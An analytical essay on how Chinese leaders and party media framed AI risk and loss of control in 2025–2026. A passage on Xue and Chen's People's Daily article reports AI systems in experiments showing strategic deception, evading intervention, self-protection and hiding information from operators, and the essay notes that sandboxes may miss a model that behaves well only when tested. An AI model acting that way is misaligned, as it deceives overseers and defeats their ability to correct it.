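The Politburo's study session on 25 April 2025 was its first on AI since October 2018. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, the obvious reason for the session was the success that winter of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture. In the English translation of Xinhua's report, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), most of Xi's remarks concern development: advanced chips, basic software, data, computing power, government procurement and the training of talent. Xinhua's Chinese text also includes a sentence, missing from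 the translation, in which Xi admits to weaknesses in basic theory and core technology.

One of the six paragraphs on Xi's speech is about risk. He said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for faster work on laws and ethical rules, along with systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. The aim was to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. China's leaders had used that phrase for years, and Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged that they mostly meant national security and China's own control over the technology rather than the technical safety of the systems.

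DigiChina's contributors disagreed about how much had changed. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called the passage Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns so far. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how closely the summary matched earlier party messages. She noted that it did not mention large language models or general AI, and that Zheng was an older kind of machine learning researcher who worked on computer vision. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy, noted that China's leaders had never before called the risks "unprecedented" and that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual in such a high-level document, but also that Xi gave no example of a risk. They seem right that Xi put more emphasis on safety without changing the direction of policy.

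Xi went further in his speech of 17 July 2026 in Shanghai. In the second of his four points, which was about risk, he called for AI to be a "trusted tool for humanity", repeated the measures from April 2025 and asked that AI remain "always under human control". Near the end he said that as AI advances, governments must keep improving their measures "to forestall loss of control" (*fangfan shikong*, 防范失控). *Shikong* is the ordinary word for losing control of something. The April 2025 summary had used only the word "controllable". But Xi did not describe how a loss of control might happen, and in his second point he also objected to countries that overstretch the idea of national security in dealing with AI.

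The official English version of the speech uses both "safety" and "security" for *anquan*. Where Xi says that China gives equal weight to development and *anquan*, the translators write that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development".

### Gao Wen's two ways of writing about AI

On 24 February 2025, two months before the April session, People's Daily published an article by Gao Wen on its theory page, in a column on studying Xi's thought. Gao directs Pengcheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen, and gave the lecture at the Politburo's 2018 session on AI. His article, *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, has a subtitle about deeply understanding Xi's statements on AI. It opens with Xi's comparison, made at the 2018 session, of AI to the lead goose that pulls the rest of the flock along.

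Gao then gives three reasons to develop AI, all of which could have appeared in an article from 2018. The first is that AI is a "strategic high ground in great power competition", and whoever leads in it will gain discourse power abroad. The second is that it will create new industries and make old ones more productive. The third is that it will improve daily life, for instance by helping doctors identify diseases and by easing traffic.

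Gao has sounded quite different elsewhere. In 2021 he was the last named author of *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略*, a paper in a Chinese engineering journal on the safety risks of artificial general intelligence. Gao and his co-authors warn that humanity could face major risks once such systems exist. They trace these risks to uninterpretable models, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an autonomous consciousness that people could not control. They propose judging a system by its capabilities, motives and behaviour. Their remedies include making models interpretable, strictly limiting the values built into them and choosing their motives with care. The Carnegie Endowment treats the paper and Gao's later lectures as an early sign that some of China's most influential scientists were thinking about catastrophic risk.

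Gao may have changed his mind between 2021 and 2025, but a simpler explanation is that he fitted each article to its purpose. Engineers reading a special issue on AI safety wanted to know what could go wrong, while the People's Daily column existed to explain the general secretary's thinking. The opening of the newspaper article gives no sign that Gao had worked on AI safety.

Beijing Institute of Technology's *5月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2025), a reading list for all staff and students, made the summary of the April session compulsory and Gao's article optional. Although Gao wrote the article before the session, the university used it to help explain the session.

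People's Daily returned to the subject soon after the session. On 12 May 2025, Beijing Normal University's weekly study bulletin carried a People's Daily article on "vigorously promoting" China's large models, as an expert commentary on Xi's selected works on economics. A text on the news site Huanqiu, probably the same article, describes large models as a foundation for general AI, which it defines as a system able to set and complete its own tasks in a complex, changing environment. The author also accuses the United States of seeking a monopoly over the whole chain from chip design to model training. As Toner noted, the Politburo summary mentioned neither large models nor general AI, but if the Huanqiu text is the same article, People's Daily could discuss both within weeks of the summary.

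### People's Daily before and after the July 2026 speech

In spring 2026, the People's Daily theory page ran a conversation with three scholars on global AI governance. The newsletter Tracking People's Daily translated most of it in *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*. The same edition of the newsletter describes a law passed in March as due to take effect in July, so the conversation almost certainly came before Xi's speech.

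The scholars are surprisingly pessimistic. Xue Lan, who heads an institute on AI governance at Tsinghua University, says the leading countries compete rather than cooperate and have little mutual trust. He blames a few countries that put up "small yard, high fences", a phrase for American technology controls. He also says countries disagree on how to understand AI's potential risks and where to draw red lines. Song Guoyou of Fudan University doubts that large AI companies want governments to lead AI governance. Tang Shiqi of Peking University worries that officials will rely more and more on advice from AI models that private companies control.

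Tang also comes closest to discussing loss of control. He says that the behaviour of generative AI "may exceed the developers' initial design", and that humans do not entirely control how it processes information. He does not describe a system that resists its operators. The scholars mostly propose joint action by governments: a UN scientific panel, shared testing of AI risks, joint limits on military AI, and common systems for tracking carbon emissions and infectious disease.

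After Xi's speech, People's Daily gave the subject a great deal of space, though its reporters and commentators approached it differently. Three days before the speech, Huan Yu Ping (2026), a pen name for commentary on world affairs, had asked countries to give up "the narrow thinking of zero-sum games". A week after it, the paper's overseas edition took up one of the questions Xi had put to his audience, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics. In a column beside the main report, Wang Meihua (2026) worries about students who hand their essays over to AI. Wang compares skipping the slow work of reading and thinking to eating bread that somebody else has chewed, which feeds you but builds no muscle.

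On 17 August the front page carried two matching columns, one on AI at home and the other on AI abroad. China Media Project (2026) compares the layout to the paired couplets that Chinese households hang beside a door. The left column centered on Xi's April 2025 formula of "beneficial, safe, and equitable" development, and the right column was about helping poorer countries catch up. David Bandurski, the project's director, interprets the message to domestic readers as a promise that the party will keep them out of danger.

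Three days later, page 9 carried a less reassuring article, *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* (Xue and Chen, 2026). It quotes Xi on human control and adds a warning he had left out, that the consequences could be severe and unpredictable if a system's goals depart from what people intend and nobody steps in. It reports that AI systems in experiments have shown "strategic deception, intervention evasion, and self-protection" and have hidden information from their operators. It adds that this has happened mainly in simulated tests but that nobody should ignore it.

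That passage is a small part of a long article. Much of the rest praises China's contribution to the world, including open-source models with more than 10 billion downloads, training for developing countries and the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xue and Chen's proposals on risk are rather ordinary: rules graded by use and level of risk, regular reassessment, and "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. These would work well enough for a medical chatbot, but they seem less likely to catch a model that behaves well because it is being tested. Xue and Chen also do not suggest who should stop such a model, or when.

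Xue's background probably explains part of this attention to control. In May 2024 he joined the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao in signing a paper in *Science* on extreme AI risks, which Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024) translated for Chinese readers. The paper lists an irreversible loss of human control among the dangers. But Xue already held these views when he took part in the spring conversation, and his answers do not mention deception or systems that evade intervention. Xi gave his speech after that conversation, and having a sentence from the general secretary to explain may have made it easier to make the point in the party's main newspaper, though Xue also had a co-author and a different brief the second time.

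### Qiushi, and an article that does not count

Qiushi's closest coverage of these events is a Xinhua report of the Politburo session, *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), which its English-language pages reprinted on 29 April 2025. The reprint gave foreign readers the official account, as one would expect from a Central Committee journal, but it contains no view from Qiushi's own editors.

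Li Shenglong, an economics professor at the Central Party School, wrote an article on AI governance that starts from Xi's remarks at the April Politburo session. According to its source line, the article comes from issue 12 of 2025 of *Hongqi Wengao* (红旗文稿), or Red Flag Manuscripts. Qiushi's publisher also produces that journal, but it has its own editors, so the article is not evidence of editorial choices at either Study Times or Qiushi. It does show that a party school professor who wants to explain a Politburo session can publish outside the school's own newspaper.

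### Different jobs or different opinions?

The articles by Zhao and Zhang in Study Times are less concerned with loss of control than Xue and Chen's in People's Daily. This need not mean that the party is divided, with the school's newspaper keen to use AI and the Central Committee's newspaper worried about it, because articles in People's Daily alone vary as widely. Gao's opening and Xue and Chen's warning both appeared on page 9 of that newspaper. Had they appeared in different newspapers, a foreign analyst might easily have concluded that one was enthusiastic and the other alarmed.

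Several concerns also appear in more than one publication. Wang's fear for students resembles Zhang's warning two months earlier that scholars may lose the ability to think for themselves. Tang tells People's Daily that models trained on human language are never completely value-neutral, and that the leading AI countries should not export systems that carry a particular set of values. He wants more non-Western languages and culture in the training data. Li Chunyan had earlier expressed concern in Study Times about the values in generated text, but mainly proposed better editing. None of these writers contradicts another on whether China should develop AI or whether the party should steer it.

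People's Daily and Study Times differ more in their readers than in their opinions. People's Daily addresses the public and, increasingly, foreigners, and the scholars it publishes write about treaties, the UN and poorer countries. Study Times is for officials, and in it Zhang proposes a continuous "academic growth file" on each scholar, which a university could start building next term. But Zhao's call for value guidance of algorithms is about as general as anything in Xue and Chen, so Study Times is not always the more practical paper.

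Timing is also a small part of the explanation, because Zhao and Zhang both published before Xi spoke of loss of control in Shanghai. They could still have mentioned loss of control. In February 2026, three months before Zhang's article, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* reported that state media had used the phrase after a leadership study session.

The functional explanation also has a weakness, because it can account for almost any difference after the fact, but it does make one prediction. Xi asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency systems in both 2025 and 2026. Local and ministry officials would have to run those systems, and Study Times exists to explain such instructions to officials. If function is the right explanation, Study Times should have published articles on the systems in the weeks after 25 April 2025 and 17 July 2026. Disagreement, or at least a real difference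 of emphasis, would become much more plausible if the paper covered the two events at length but repeatedly passed over the paragraphs on risk.
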